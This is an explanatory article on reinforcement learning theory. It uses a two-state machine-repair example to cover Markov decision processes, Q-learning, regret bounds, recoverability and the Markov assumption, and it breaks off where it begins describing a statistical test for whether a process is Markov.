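# When a problem is suited to reinforcement learning: the Markov decision process assumption and what happens when it fails

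## Markov decision processes and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to act over many steps to collect as much reward as it can. In problems of this kind, such as playing a board game, steering a robot or maintaining a factory, each choice changes the situation in which the next one is made. Most RL theory describes these problems with a single mathematical model, the Markov decision process (MDP).

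The Markov decision process is older than reinforcement learning methods and comes from operations research, the mathematical study of how to run factories, fleets and supply systems. Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, described multi-stage decision processes, in which a set of variables describes the state of a system and somebody has to make a decision at certain times. Working at the RAND Corporation, Bellman (1957) took up a problem about replacing industrial equipment in *A Markovian Decision Process*. The machine in that paper has several possible sources of failure, and its state is the number of items it has produced since each source was last examined. The decision is whether to carry on producing, inspect, repair or fit new parts, and the aim is the lowest expected cost per item.

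### A machine that wears out

Bellman's machine has too many states to work through by hand, but a machine with two states can illustrate every part of the model. Each morning the machine is either Good or Worn, and an operator decides whether to run it or repair it. Running it when Good earns 10 and has a 0.2 probability of leaving it Worn. Running it when Worn earns 4, and it stays Worn. A repair takes the whole day, earns nothing, and makes the machine Good by the next morning.

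In reinforcement learning, the operator is called the agent and the machine is called the environment. The state, here Good or Worn, is the description of the situation on which the future depends in the model. The actions are Run and Repair. A transition is the move from one day's state to the next, and the reward is the number that follows each action.

Formally, an MDP consists of a set S of states, a set A of actions, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), a reward function R(s, a) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s, and R(s, a) is the average reward for doing so. Both depend only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier, which is called the Markov property. For example, once the operator knows that the machine is Worn today, its earlier history does not improve the prediction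 of tomorrow's state or today's earnings.

The discount factor sets how much later rewards count. The agent tries to maximise the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is today's reward, r₁ tomorrow's, and so on. With γ = 0.9, a payment of 10 tomorrow counts as 9 today, and the same payment a week from now as about 4.8. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives discounting two roles: it keeps the sum finite when the process never ends, and it favours reaching a reward sooner. It can also stand for a real risk of stopping. In the textbook section *Reinforcement Learning Problem*, a factor of 0.9 is equivalent to a 0.1 chance that the agent leaves the game at any step, which for the machine would mean an operator who expects about ten more days of business.

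A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in each state. "Always run" and "run when Good, repair when Worn" are both policies. The value of a state under a policy, V(s), is the expected discounted total for an agent that starts in s and follows the policy. The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the expected discounted total for an agent that first takes action a in state s, whether or not the policy gives that action, and follows the policy afterwards.

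Nobody has to add up an endless series to find these numbers. The value of today's state equals today's expected reward plus γ times the expected value of tomorrow's state, so a few linear equations are enough. For the policy of always running:

V(Worn) = 4 + 0.9 × V(Worn), which gives 40.

V(Good) = 10 + 0.9 × [0.8 × V(Good) + 0.2 × 40], which gives about 61.4.

For the policy of repairing whenever the machine is Worn:

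V(Worn) = 0 + 0.9 × V(Good).

V(Good) = 10 + 0.9 × [0.8 × V(Good) + 0.2 × V(Worn)].

Substituting the first equation into the second gives V(Good) = 10 + 0.882 × V(Good), so V(Good) is about 84.7 and V(Worn) about 76.3. The policy earns nothing for a day instead of 4, but it nearly doubles the value of a Worn machine.

That shows only that repairing beats one rival. To show that no policy does better, one needs the Bellman optimality equation:

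V∗(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V∗(s′) ]

Here V∗ is the highest value that any policy can achieve, and the sum runs over all possible next states s′. In words: the best achievable value of a state is what the best action there brings, counting both its immediate reward and the discounted average of the best achievable values of the states that may follow. The expression inside the brackets is the optimal Q-value of the action, Q∗(s, a). When the sets of states and actions are finite and γ is below 1, only one set of values satisfies the equation. For the machine they are these:

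| State | Action | Reward now | Next state | Q∗ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Run | 10 | Good (0.8) or Worn (0.2) | 84.7 |
| Good | Repair | 0 | Good | 76.3 |
| Worn | Run | 4 | Worn | 72.6 |
| Worn | Repair | 0 | Good | 76.3 |

The repairing policy already takes the action with the higher Q-value in each state, so it is optimal. Running a Worn machine for one more day and repairing it the day after lowers the value by only about 3.6, whereas running it every day without repair lowers the value from 76.3 to 40.

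The myopic action is the one with the highest immediate reward. For a Worn machine that is Run, which earns 4, while Repair earns 0. Run is the wrong action here because, by the same equations, Repair is better when γ exceeds about 0.43. Below that threshold, future rewards count for so little that the operator should choose Run. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, so the myopic action is best by definition.

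In 1957, Bellman studied how the undiscounted total over N steps grows as N increases. He proved that under certain conditions it grows in proportion to N, at a rate that does not depend on the starting state. The repairing policy is also much better by this measure. A Good machine runs for five days on average before it wears out, then loses a day to repair, so it earns an average of 50 every six days, or about 8.3 a day. An operator who never repairs earns 4 a day in the long run.

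### Planning and learning

So far the operator has needed only the machine's probabilities and payments, not any experience of the machine. Computing a good policy from a known or estimated model, without further trial and error, is called planning. Bellman called his approach to it dynamic programming. One such method, value iteration, starts with any guess at the values and repeatedly updates them using the right-hand side of the optimality equation. Starting from zeros, the first pass gives 10 for Good and 4 for Worn, with Run the better action in both states because one pass covers only one day. The second pass gives 17.9 and 9.0, and Repair becomes the better action for a Worn machine. Further passes change the values but not the policy, and the values converge to 84.7 and 76.3.

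Reinforcement learning is for an agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities and rewards of its environment. When these are known and there are few enough states to list in a table, dynamic programming is enough, as Murphy notes, but typically they are unknown and the agent has to learn a policy from experience. *Reinforcement Learning Problem* describes an agent that starts with only a list of states and a list of actions. In one example, a small game with 250 states, monsters can damage the agent and a repair station can undo the damage. Going to the station seems pointless until the agent learns that being attacked again while damaged brings a penalty. It isn't told what "damaged" means, so it has to discover the connection by chance while looking for prizes.

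The best-known method for learning in this situation is Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989. As Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, present it, the agent keeps a table with an estimated Q-value for every pair of state and action. After each step, in which it took action a in state s, received reward r and arrived in state s′, it changes one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ]

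The rule adds the reward just received to the discounted estimate for the best action b in the new state, then moves the old estimate part of the way towards that total. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. The transition probabilities do not appear in the rule and affect the updates only through how often each next state occurs.

Four days with the machine show how this works. Set every entry to 0 and let α be 0.5.

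1. The operator runs the Good machine, earns 10, and it stays Good. The entry for running a Good machine rises to 5.
2. The operator runs it again and earns 10, but this time it wears out. The same entry rises to 7.5, since the entries for Worn are still 0 and add nothing.
3. The operator runs the Worn machine and earns 4. The entry for running a Worn machine rises to 2.
4. The operator repairs it and earns nothing. But the machine is now Good, where the best entry is 7.5, so the entry for repairing a Worn machine rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 7.5, or about 3.4.

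Repair now has a higher estimated value than running, 3.4 to 2, although no repair has itself produced a reward. This happens because credit for later rewards passes backwards through the estimates, one step at a time. The estimates are still far from the true values of 76.3 and 72.6, and different random outcomes would have produced a different table.

What happened on the fourth day also depended on the choice to repair the machine, although the table favoured running it. On the third evening the entries for a Worn machine were 2 for running and 0 for repairing. An operator who always took the action with the higher entry would have run the machine every day from then on. The entry for running would have climbed towards 40, while the entry for repairing would have stayed at 0 because repairing was never tried. To avoid this, the agent needs exploration, which means taking actions to learn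 about them and accepting less expected reward now. Watkins and Dayan proved that the table converges to the optimal Q-values under conditions that include trying every action in every state again and again.

Exploration has no counterpart in supervised learning, where a program learns from examples that come with the right answer. A supervised learner would get a list of machines, each labelled "run" or "repair". The RL agent gets only a number for the action it took. It cannot tell from a payment of 4 whether the other action would have been better, and the benefit of a repair arrives over the following days, as income from running. Working out which earlier action deserves the credit is called the credit assignment problem. The agent's data also depend on its behaviour. An operator who never repairs will see only Worn machines after the first breakdown.

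### What the model takes for granted

The case for repair and the methods for finding it depend on five assumptions. A small change to the machine can make any of them false.

1. Actions have later consequences. Repair pays because today's action affects tomorrow's state. If a hire firm delivered a machine in random condition every morning, whatever the operator had done the day before, the myopic action would always be right. An MDP can describe this case too (it is one form of what researchers call a contextual bandit), but looking ahead would gain nothing.

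2. The state is sufficient and visible. If the chance of wearing out rose with the number of days since the last repair, "Good" would lump together machines with different futures. Bellman's counts of items since the last examination carry exactly this sort of information. Visibility is a separate matter. Good and Worn might be all that anyone needs to know, and the operator might still be unable to tell which it is without opening the machine.

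3. The rules hold still. P and R carry no date. Suppose that the market changed, so that a Good machine earned 5 a day while a Worn one still earned 4. Running a Worn machine for ever would still be worth 40, but repairing it would be worth at most 39.2. The old policy would now be the wrong one, and an operator who had learned a table of Q-values under the old prices would have to learn it again.

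4. The rules do not depend on the policy. P(s′ | s, a) contains the action but not the habit behind it. A repair firm that noticed that this operator always calls at the first sign of wear might start doing worse work. The effect of a repair would then depend on how the operator behaves in general, and no fixed table of transition probabilities for Good and Worn would describe it.

5. The goal is a sum of step rewards. The operator in the example wants the highest expected discounted total and is indifferent to how the payments bunch together. An operator who wanted above all to keep the chance of a ruinous month below one in a hundred would care about the whole run of payments, and rewards that depend only on today's state and action cannot express that.

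## What is guaranteed when the model holds

Four main results hold for a finite MDP: a simple optimal policy exists, planning finds it, Q-learning finds it from experience, and a good learner's total losses grow slowly. In all four proofs, P(s′ | s, a) and R(s, a) are constants. The state must therefore be visible and contain all the information relevant to the next state and reward, and the transition and reward rules must not change with time or with the policy. None of the results requires actions to have later consequences, and their other assumptions differ.

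### A simple optimal policy exists

Every finite MDP has at least one deterministic optimal policy, as Murphy notes, and this policy can stay the same at every step. A policy that uses the whole history, changes over time, or chooses actions at random cannot do better.

By the Markov property, two histories that end in the same state leave the operator with the same prospects, so the same action is best after both. The date doesn't matter either, because the rules are fixed and the future is endless. A Worn machine has the same prospects on day 3 as on day 3,000. Choosing randomly between two actions has an expected value equal to a weighted average of their Q∗ values, which cannot exceed the larger one. A table with one action per state is therefore enough, and the two-state machine has only four such tables to compare.

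The argument fails when there is an end date, because the best action then also depends on the number of days left. If the firm closes tonight, the operator should run a Worn machine and earn 4, because nobody will use a repaired one. With two days left, repair is better, by 9 to 7.6. The state should therefore include the number of days left.

### Planning converges at a known speed

The Bellman operator uses the right-hand side of the Bellman optimality equation to turn one table of values into another. We can apply it to two tables whose entries differ by at most e in any state.

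1. For a given state and action, R(s, a) is the same in both calculations and cancels.
2. The two averages over next states differ by at most e, because they use the same probabilities.
3. Discounting reduces this difference to at most γe.
4. Choosing the best action cannot widen it. If the totals for each action differ by at most γe, so do the largest totals.

The operator leaves V∗ unchanged, so each round of value iteration brings the estimate closer to it:

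maxₛ |Vₖ₊₁(s) − V∗(s)| ≤ γ maxₛ |Vₖ(s) − V∗(s)|

Mathematicians call such an operator a contraction. This property also explains why the optimality equation has only one solution. If there were two, the operator would have to leave both unchanged and also bring them closer together, which is impossible.

At γ = 0.9, 44 rounds cut the error a hundredfold, since 0.9⁴⁴ is about 0.0097. For the machine, starting from zeros, the largest error falls from 84.7 to 74.7 and then 67.3 in the first two rounds, and after 44 rounds it is at most about 0.8. At γ = 0.99, the same reduction takes 459 rounds. At γ = 1, the argument no longer guarantees convergence, so another condition is needed, such as certainty that the process will end.

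A planner makes its mistakes on paper, so it needs no way back from them.

### Q-learning converges from any sufficiently varied data

Watkins and Dayan's theorem on Q-learning gives convergence with probability 1 if rewards are bounded and the learning rates for each pair of state and action satisfy two conditions:

α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … = ∞  and  α₁² + α₂² + α₃² + … < ∞

Here αᵢ is the learning rate the i-th time the agent tries that action in that state. The first condition implies that the agent never stops trying that action in that state, since otherwise the sum would be finite.

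Rates of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on satisfy both conditions. Rates of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on shrink too fast, so the initial guess always keeps at least half its weight in the entry. The fixed rate of 0.5 from the operator's first four days does not shrink at all. Even if all the other entries are already right, running a Good machine gives a target of 86.3 if it stays Good and 78.6 if it wears out. Each update moves the entry halfway towards the latest target, so the entry never settles at 84.7.

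The proof represents each step of experience as a card listing the state, action, reward and next state. The deck defines an artificial decision process in which taking an action replays a card, chosen with probabilities set by the learning rates. Q-learning's current estimates are exactly the optimal Q-values of this artificial process. As the deck grows, the artificial process's transition probabilities and average rewards approach those of the real one.

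That last step uses the Markov property and the fixed rules, because every card for running a Good machine has to come from the same distribution. If the market changed halfway through, the deck would mix old prices with new ones. If "Good" covered two sorts of machine, part of the state would be hidden, and the mix of cards would depend on how the operator had behaved.

These premises are sufficient, but some can be weakened. *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning* (Tsitsiklis, 1994) proves convergence under more general conditions. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (Majeed, 2021) extends the analysis to some processes without the Markov property, in which histories that share a label also share their Q-values.

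If the agent's experience is varied enough, the result does not depend on how it explored. The update uses the highest value recorded for the new state, whatever the agent does there next, so the algorithm can learn from data collected by old versions of a policy or, as Murphy points out, from the logs of a system that never used RL. The episodes do not have to be consecutive.

A related method called SARSA uses the entry for the action the agent takes next, so its table estimates the value of the agent's behaviour, including its experiments. If the operator follows the table but takes a random action on one day in ten, SARSA's entry for running a Good machine settles at about 81.3. Q-learning's entry settles at 84.7 with the same data, because it estimates what the machine would be worth to an operator who no longer experimented.

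### How much a learner loses on the way

The convergence theorem sets no limit on how long learning takes or how much it costs. Regret measures the cost. If ρ∗ is the highest average reward per step that any policy can achieve, the regret after T steps is

T ρ∗ − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T)

An operator who never repairs the machine earns 4 a day instead of the best possible 8.3, so the regret grows by about 4.3 every day. The daily increase shrinks towards zero for a learner that finds the right policy.

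How fast it can shrink depends partly on how hard the states are to reach from one another. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010) introduced the diameter D to measure this in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*. Each ordered pair of states has a policy that gets from the first to the second in the fewest steps on average, and D is the largest of these averages. A Worn machine becomes Good in one day, and a Good machine takes five days of running on average to become Worn, so here D = 5.

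The UCRL2 algorithm explores through optimism. It counts what has happened after each action and uses the counts to work out which MDPs are still plausible. It then picks the one with the highest achievable average reward and follows a policy that is nearly optimal for it. It recalculates when the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled. The agent loses little if the favourable model is right, and otherwise collects data that help to rule it out.

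With S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, UCRL2's regret is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

34 · D · S · √(A · T · log(T/δ))

The square root comes from sampling error. After n visits to a pair, the error in its estimated probabilities is of order 1/√n, and the sum 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√n is about 2√n. The diameter D determines how much reward a wrong prediction can lose. Starting in one state rather than another can reduce total reward by at most about D, because the agent could travel from the worse state to the better one in D steps on average and would miss at most 1 unit of reward per step.

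Regret of order √T means that the average loss per step falls like 1/√T, so a tenfold reduction takes about a hundred times as many steps. No algorithm can improve on this rate for all MDPs. Jaksch and colleagues proved that for any algorithm, once S, A, D and T are large enough, some MDP with those values of S, A and D has expected regret of at least 0.015 · √(DSAT) after T steps.

Apart from constants and logarithms, the upper bound exceeds this lower bound by a factor of √(DS). Later work reduced this gap. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2020), in *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality*, proved a bound of order √(DΓSAT) for a variant of UCRL2, where Γ is the largest number of possible next states after any action. *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (2019) presents UCRL-V, an algorithm whose bound of √(DSAT) matches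 the lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

All these are worst-case bounds. When the best policy's average reward exceeds the second best's by a gap g, UCRL2's expected regret eventually grows only like D²S²A · log(T)/g. The smallest achievable multiplier of log(T) is less settled. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) derives a simple upper bound on it of order SA · D³/g², with g defined similarly, and leaves open whether the bound can be tightened to SA · D²/g.

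The regret proofs require fixed rules and a finite diameter, but not discounting. If the rules change, counts collected before the change become misleading, and dynamic regret replaces comparison with one fixed policy.

### A way back from mistakes

The diameter is finite only if the agent can get from every state to every other. Suppose the machine has an unlabelled switch that either doubles all future earnings or wrecks the machine, so that it never earns anything again. Either way, the machine is a finite MDP with fixed rules, and the operator can find out what the switch does only by flipping it.

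An operator loses about 8.3 a day by never flipping the switch in the first world, or by flipping it in the second. If the operator flips it with probability p, the expected loss is 8.3 × (1 − p) a day in the first world and 8.3 × p in the second. Whatever the value of p, the loss is at least 4.2 a day in one of the two worlds, so any learner without prior knowledge has regret that grows in proportion to T in at least one of them.

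Recoverability is therefore a separate assumption, not part of the definition of an MDP. Q-learning's convergence theorem assumes it implicitly by requiring the learner to try every action in every state infinitely often. Once a machine is wrecked, its operator can never again try an action in the Good state. A simulator avoids this problem because it can be reset.

Even without a trap, an agent can incur more regret when it does not know which states it can reach. In an example from *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018), if a parameter ε is above zero, the best average reward is 1 and the diameter is 1/ε. If ε is exactly zero, the best average reward is 1/2 and the diameter is infinite. An agent that does not know ε cannot tell whether a state is very hard to reach or unreachable, so it has to keep trying to reach it. The paper proves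 that no efficient learner can keep its regret logarithmic when the diameter is infinite.

Recoverability matters more than the Markov property for learning in the limit. In *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, Ryabko and Hutter (2008) dropped the Markov property and let observations and rewards depend on the entire history. They asked when a single policy can achieve the best long-run average reward in every environment of a given class, without being told which one it is in.

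Their condition, value-stability, compares two agents. One has made k choices, possibly all bad, and then learns how the environment works. The other has acted optimally from the start. The environment is value-stable if, whatever the history, the first agent can catch up to within a loss that grows more slowly than k, such as √k. (The formal definition also allows an arbitrarily small error per step and a small probability of failure, which must not depend on the history.) They proved that for any countable class of such environments, there is a policy that achieves the best long-run average reward in all of them. Every finite MDP in which some policy keeps returning to every state is value-stable.

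Recovery must be fast, not just possible. In Ryabko and Hutter's counterexample, action a always gives a reward of 1. Action b gives nothing in one environment. In each of the others, b gives 2 once the agent has chosen a often enough and then chosen b more times in a row than it has ever chosen a. The threshold for "often enough" differs between environments, so a failed test never rules out a later reward from b. An agent that keeps testing b needs longer and longer tests. Where b never gives a reward, these tests repeatedly lower the agent's average reward to 1/2, although always choosing a would give an average of 1. An agent that stops testing misses the reward of 2 in some other environment. Recovery is always possible here, but it can take about as long as the entire preceding history, and no policy succeeds in every environment in the class.

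Value-stability is not necessary, since some classes without it are still learnable. The theorem also gives no learning speed, and the policy in its proof tests one candidate environment after another, which is impractical. The Markov property adds a policy that needs only the current state, a table of manageable form, and a learning rate. For environments with traps, Ryabko and Hutter prove a weaker guarantee that, under a similar condition, a policy can achieve the long-run average reward still attainable after the worst possible start. That average is zero in the world where the switch wrecks the machine.

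### What a true MDP still does not guarantee

The convergence theorem for Q-learning covers only a table with a separate entry for each state-action pair. Large problems need a function with shared parameters, such as a neural network, where changing one estimate changes others. The contraction argument can then fail.

Suppose a program estimates the value of state X as w and that of state Y as 2w, where w is a single adjustable number that starts at 1. Moving from X to Y gives no reward, the episode ends at Y, and both true values are 0. With γ = 0.9, the target for X is 0.9 × 2w, or 1.8w, which is above the current estimate, so the program raises w. This raises the estimate for Y by twice as much, so the target also rises and stays above the estimate for X. With a learning rate of 0.1, each update multiplies w by 1.08, and after a hundred updates w is about 2,200. Updates at Y would counteract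 this growth, since each multiplies w by 0.6, but data collected under another policy may contain many moves out of X and few visits to Y.

Learning can diverge when a program combines function approximation, targets built from its own estimates (bootstrapping), and data from a policy other than the one it is evaluating. Murphy discusses this combination as the "deadly triad". A classic counterexample by Baird has seven states, two actions and no rewards, so the correct values are all zero. Setting the eight parameters to zero would represent these values exactly, yet the parameters grow without limit during learning.

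The standard method converges with a linear function and data from the policy being evaluated. Practitioners often compute targets from an older, frozen copy of the network, which helps but began as a heuristic. Murphy reports a 2024 proof that value estimates from a neural network converge even on another policy's data, provided that the network is wide enough, normalises its internal signals and keeps its final weights bounded. This guarantee depends on the network's design as well as the MDP assumptions.

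They also do not keep the amount of data needed within practical limits. For about the first 6.2 million days, or 17,000 years, the UCRL2 bound for the two-state machine with δ = 0.05 is larger than the loss of an operator who earns nothing. The constants in the bound are loose, and simple methods can find the repair rule far sooner, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

Larger problems are harder still. A workshop with twenty such machines has 2²⁰ joint states, about a million, and as many joint actions. A table with an entry for each state-action pair would have over a trillion entries, and visiting each once, at one per second, would take about 35,000 years. If the machines do not affect one another, the operator can learn about each separately, with four entries per machine. The general definition of an MDP does not provide this independence, so it is additional knowledge about the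 problem.

These guarantees also don't cover safety during learning. Q-learning's convergence theorem requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state forever, including harmful ones. A regret bound limits the total loss but not how bad any single mistake can be. The bound also scales with the range of rewards. If one action could give a reward of -10,000 when a day's reward is ordinarily between 0 and 10, the bound becomes about a thousand times larger.

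### Guarantees and their premises

In the table, "fixed rules" means that the probabilities and rewards depend neither on the date nor on the policy.

| Guarantee | Premises of the proof | Not required |
|---|---|---|
| A deterministic, unchanging optimal policy exists | Finite states and actions, Markov property, visible state, fixed rules, discounted sum with no end date | A way back from mistakes |
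| Value iteration cuts the error by a factor of γ per round | Markov property, fixed rules, known probabilities and rewards, γ below 1 | Exploration, a way back from mistakes |
| Q-learning converges to Q∗ | Markov property, visible state, fixed rules, bounded rewards, separate table entries, endless trials of every pair, suitable learning rates | Known probabilities, a particular way of exploring |
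| Regret grows like √T, up to logarithms | Finite states and actions, Markov property, visible state, fixed rules, bounded rewards, finite diameter | Known probabilities, discounting |
| One policy achieves the best long-run average across a class of environments | Countable class, value-stability | Markov property, visible state, constant transition probabilities |

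## The Markov property and the choice of state

A description of the situation has the Markov property if, for every history, every action a, and every possible next state s′ and reward r,

P(s′, r | current state, a, everything earlier) = P(s′, r | current state, a)

"Everything earlier" means all the previous states, actions and rewards. These may have strongly influenced the current state. The equation only requires the current state to contain any information from the past that helps predict what happens next.

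Whether the Markov property holds depends on the choice of state. Suppose that wear is not random, and that after each repair the machine is Good for exactly five days and Worn on the sixth morning. If the state records only whether the machine is Good or Worn, the process is not Markov. A Good day is followed by a Worn one a fifth of the time, but the number of days since the last repair determines exactly when this happens. Using that number as the state makes the process Markov, and also deterministic.

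The missing count does not always affect the decision. With the earlier payments, the best rule is still to repair the machine only when it is Worn. But suppose the machine ruins a batch on its fifth day and loses 20 instead of earning 10. Running it until it is Worn brings in 20 every six days, while repairing it on the fifth morning brings in 40 every five days. An operator who sees only "Good" cannot tell which morning is the fifth.

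### The whole history as the state

Hutter (2014) points out in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* that any process formally becomes an MDP if the state is everything the agent has seen and done so far. The state then leaves out nothing from the past that could improve the prediction. This works even if the rules change over time, since the length of the history gives the current time step.

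The price is the number of states. Take an agent that receives one of 4 observations at each step and chooses between 2 actions. The number of possible histories with ten observations and the nine actions between them is

4¹⁰ × 2⁹ = 536,870,912

An agent that completed one such history every second would need 17 years to see them all, even if it never repeated one. Each further step multiplies the number of histories by eight.

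If the state is the full history, no state occurs twice in a single long run without resets, because each history is longer than the one before. Each state therefore gets one trial of one action, while Q-learning needs infinitely many. The Bellman equation is also less useful because, as Hutter notes, it relates the value of each history to the values of longer ones, without end.

An agent can therefore learn only if it treats some different histories as alike. A neural network with memory can learn from data which histories to group together. A simpler method is to keep only the last few steps. If the last k observations and the actions between them are enough to predict what follows, the process is a k-th-order MDP. In the example above, keeping two observations and the action between them gives 32 states, keeping three observations gives 256, and keeping four gives 2,048.

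### Small additions that restore the property

Often the designer knows what is missing, and one or two extra numbers are enough.

A photograph of a ball in mid-air shows where the ball is but not whether it is rising or falling. Including velocity in the state along with position resolves this, and two positions in quick succession are enough to estimate the velocity. This is why Hutter describes classical physics as roughly second-order Markov.

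*Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, 2026) measured the effect of hiding velocities in CartPole, a simulated task in which a program pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. The program normally sees two positions and two velocities. With the velocities set to zero, a standard policy averaged 43 out of a possible 500, while a policy that also received the two previous observations scored 500. With the velocities visible, both kinds of policy scored 500, so the extra history did no harm.

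A deadline makes the remaining time part of the state, as it did for the firm that closes tonight. Control theorists have long known this, but Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues found in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) that RL researchers had largely overlooked it, even in popular benchmarks. Their simplest example has two states. The agent starts in A, where it can stay for a reward of 0 or jump to B for a reward of 1. B has no exit and gives a reward of −1 per step. If the episode lasts ten steps, the best plan is to stay for nine and jump on the tenth, for a total of 1. An agent that jumps at once gets −8. An agent that can't observe the time has to follow the same rule at every step in A, so the best it can do is never jump, for a total of 0.

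Leaving the remaining time out of the state can also corrupt the learned values. In another example from Pardo and colleagues, the agent moves around a grid with a prize of 50 in one corner and 20 in the opposite one. Each move gives a reward of -1, and the episode ends after three steps. A third of the moves are the last of their episode, so their targets contain no future reward. The targets for the other two thirds include the value of the next cell, and a table without the remaining time averages the two kinds. Value therefore spreads outwards from the prizes. By their formula, with a discount factor of 0.99, the cell next to the larger prize has a value of 49, the next one out about 31, then 20, then 12. The last of these cells has a positive value even though it is four moves from the prize and the agent has only three. The trained agent always sets off towards the nearest prize, whether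 or not it can get there. An agent with a separate table for each number of remaining steps stays where it is when there is too little time.

Without the clock, the rules also appear to depend on the policy. An agent that stays in its starting cell for all T steps of an episode sees the episode end there once every T steps, while an agent that always leaves at once never sees it end there. The chance of the episode ending in that cell is therefore not a fixed number that either agent could learn.

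Pardo and colleagues then trained PPO, a widely used RL algorithm, on 19 simulated control tasks with and without the remaining time as an input. Including the remaining time improved the results on several tasks. Without it, training often went badly wrong when there was no discounting. On a task that rewards a one-legged robot for travelling forwards, the agent given the remaining time learned to throw itself ahead in the last moments.

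This leap would be a mistake if the robot were meant to keep going, so the right state depends on the goal as well as on the environment. Programmers often cut training into short episodes only to give the agent more varied experience. In that case, the remedy is to leave the clock out of the state and, at each cut-off, add the estimated value of the last state, as if the run had continued. An agent trained this way on 200-step episodes kept hopping for at least a million steps.

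When actions take effect after a delay, the state must also include all the actions still pending. Suppose the operator's orders reach the workshop a day late and the machine is Worn this morning. The best order today then depends on yesterday's order. If yesterday's order was to repair the machine, it will be Good tomorrow, and today's order should be to run it. If yesterday's order was to run it, today's should be to repair it.

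With a delay of d steps, the state has to include the d actions that the agent has chosen and the environment has not yet carried out. Each of them can be any of the A actions, so S states become

S × Aᵈ

For the machine with a delay of one day, that is 4 states. A robot that receives 50 commands a second and responds after a fifth of a second has a delay of ten steps, and with only four possible commands the number of states grows by a factor of 4¹⁰, or about a million. Adding the pending commands to the state is therefore practical only when the delay is short. If the agent knows the effect of every action and chance plays no part, it can instead work out which state the environment will be in when the new command takes effect, and look up the best action for that state in a table of the original size.

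### Descriptions that work without the property

The Markov property is sufficient for the guarantees in the previous section, but an agent can sometimes learn to act optimally from a description that lacks it. Hutter constructed an example with four states, here called A1, A2, B1 and B2. There is only one action, so the only task is to learn the values. With γ = 0.9 they are as follows:

| State | Reward | Next state | Value |
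|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.24 | A2 or B1, equally likely | 4.74 |
| A2 | 0 | B1 | 4.74 |
| B1 | 0.76 | A1 or B2, equally likely | 5.26 |
| B2 | 1 | A1 | 5.26 |

Now suppose the agent sees only the letter. This description is far from Markov. From A1 the next letter is A half the time, and from A2 it is never A, so earlier letters help to predict the next one. But both A states have the same value, because A1's immediate reward is 0.24 higher than A2's and its discounted expected future reward is 0.24 lower. A table with one entry for A and one for B can therefore hold the correct values.

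Hutter proved that this works in general. Suppose that all the histories in a group have the same optimal Q-value for each action, and that a planner treats each group as a single state, averaging the transition probabilities and rewards of its members. Each member satisfies the Bellman optimality equation with the shared Q-values, so any weighted average of the members does too, and the shared Q-values solve the equation for the groups. That equation has only one solution, so the planner finds the right Q-values whatever weights it uses, and the policy it derives from them is optimal for the original process.

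The same condition is enough for learning. According to Majeed and Hutter's *On Q-learning Convergence for Non-Markov Decision Processes*, Q-learning converges to the optimal Q-values if grouped histories share them and the groups meet the other conditions of the original theorem. The average update may differ from one history to the next, but it always moves the table towards the same solution. The condition is also necessary, since one table entry cannot equal two different Q-values. In the four-state example, Q-learning converged to the correct values from initial estimates of 8 and 3.

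The condition can hold even when the environment's rules change over time. Majeed describes a lock whose probability of accepting the right key depends on how often it has accepted keys over its entire past. The rewards exactly offset the changes in that probability, so the Q-values stay constant and Q-learning finds them. Such exact cancellation must be rare outside constructed examples.

Approximate agreement is easier to come by, and the guarantee for it is weaker. If the optimal Q-values within each group differ by at most ε, the planner's policy loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)² in value. At γ = 0.9 that is 200ε. Hutter used this bound to show that a limited number of groups is enough for any process at all. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a tolerated loss of ε′, it is at most

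(3 / (ε′(1 − γ)³))ᴬ

For two actions, γ = 0.9 and a loss of 1 out of a possible 10, this gives nine million groups, regardless of how many observations there are or how far back their influence reaches. But sorting histories into these groups requires knowing their optimal Q-values, and an agent that knew those would not need the groups. The result is mainly useful to a designer who can give the learner a range of candidate groupings, because it shows that a good grouping need not be Markov.

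Majeed leaves open whether the convergence proof for Q-learning extends to approximate groups. *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control Under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments* proves convergence for a broad class of non-Markov environments under other conditions and identifies the limit. But a table that converges may not reach the optimal Q-values, and it cannot reach them when histories with the same label have different optimal Q-values.

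If states share only their best action, an agent that cannot tell them apart can learn the wrong action. The operator's rule held in the first version of the five-day machine, where every Good day had the same best action but not the same value, but it fails in a counterexample by Hutter. There, the agent maximizes only the immediate reward (γ = 0). In state 0, action α gives a reward of 1/6 and action β gives nothing. In state 1, α gives 1 and β gives 1/2, so α is better in both states. However, α always leads to state 0, while β leads to either state with equal probability. If the agent cannot tell the states apart and tries each action for a long stretch, α gives 1/6 on average and β gives 1/4, so the agent learns to prefer β. The same reversal occurs in this example for any γ below 0.4, and in other examples at higher values.

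### Testing for the property

When nobody knows whether a description is Markov, recorded data can help. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*, developed what they believe is the first valid statistical test for sequential decisions. It works in four steps:

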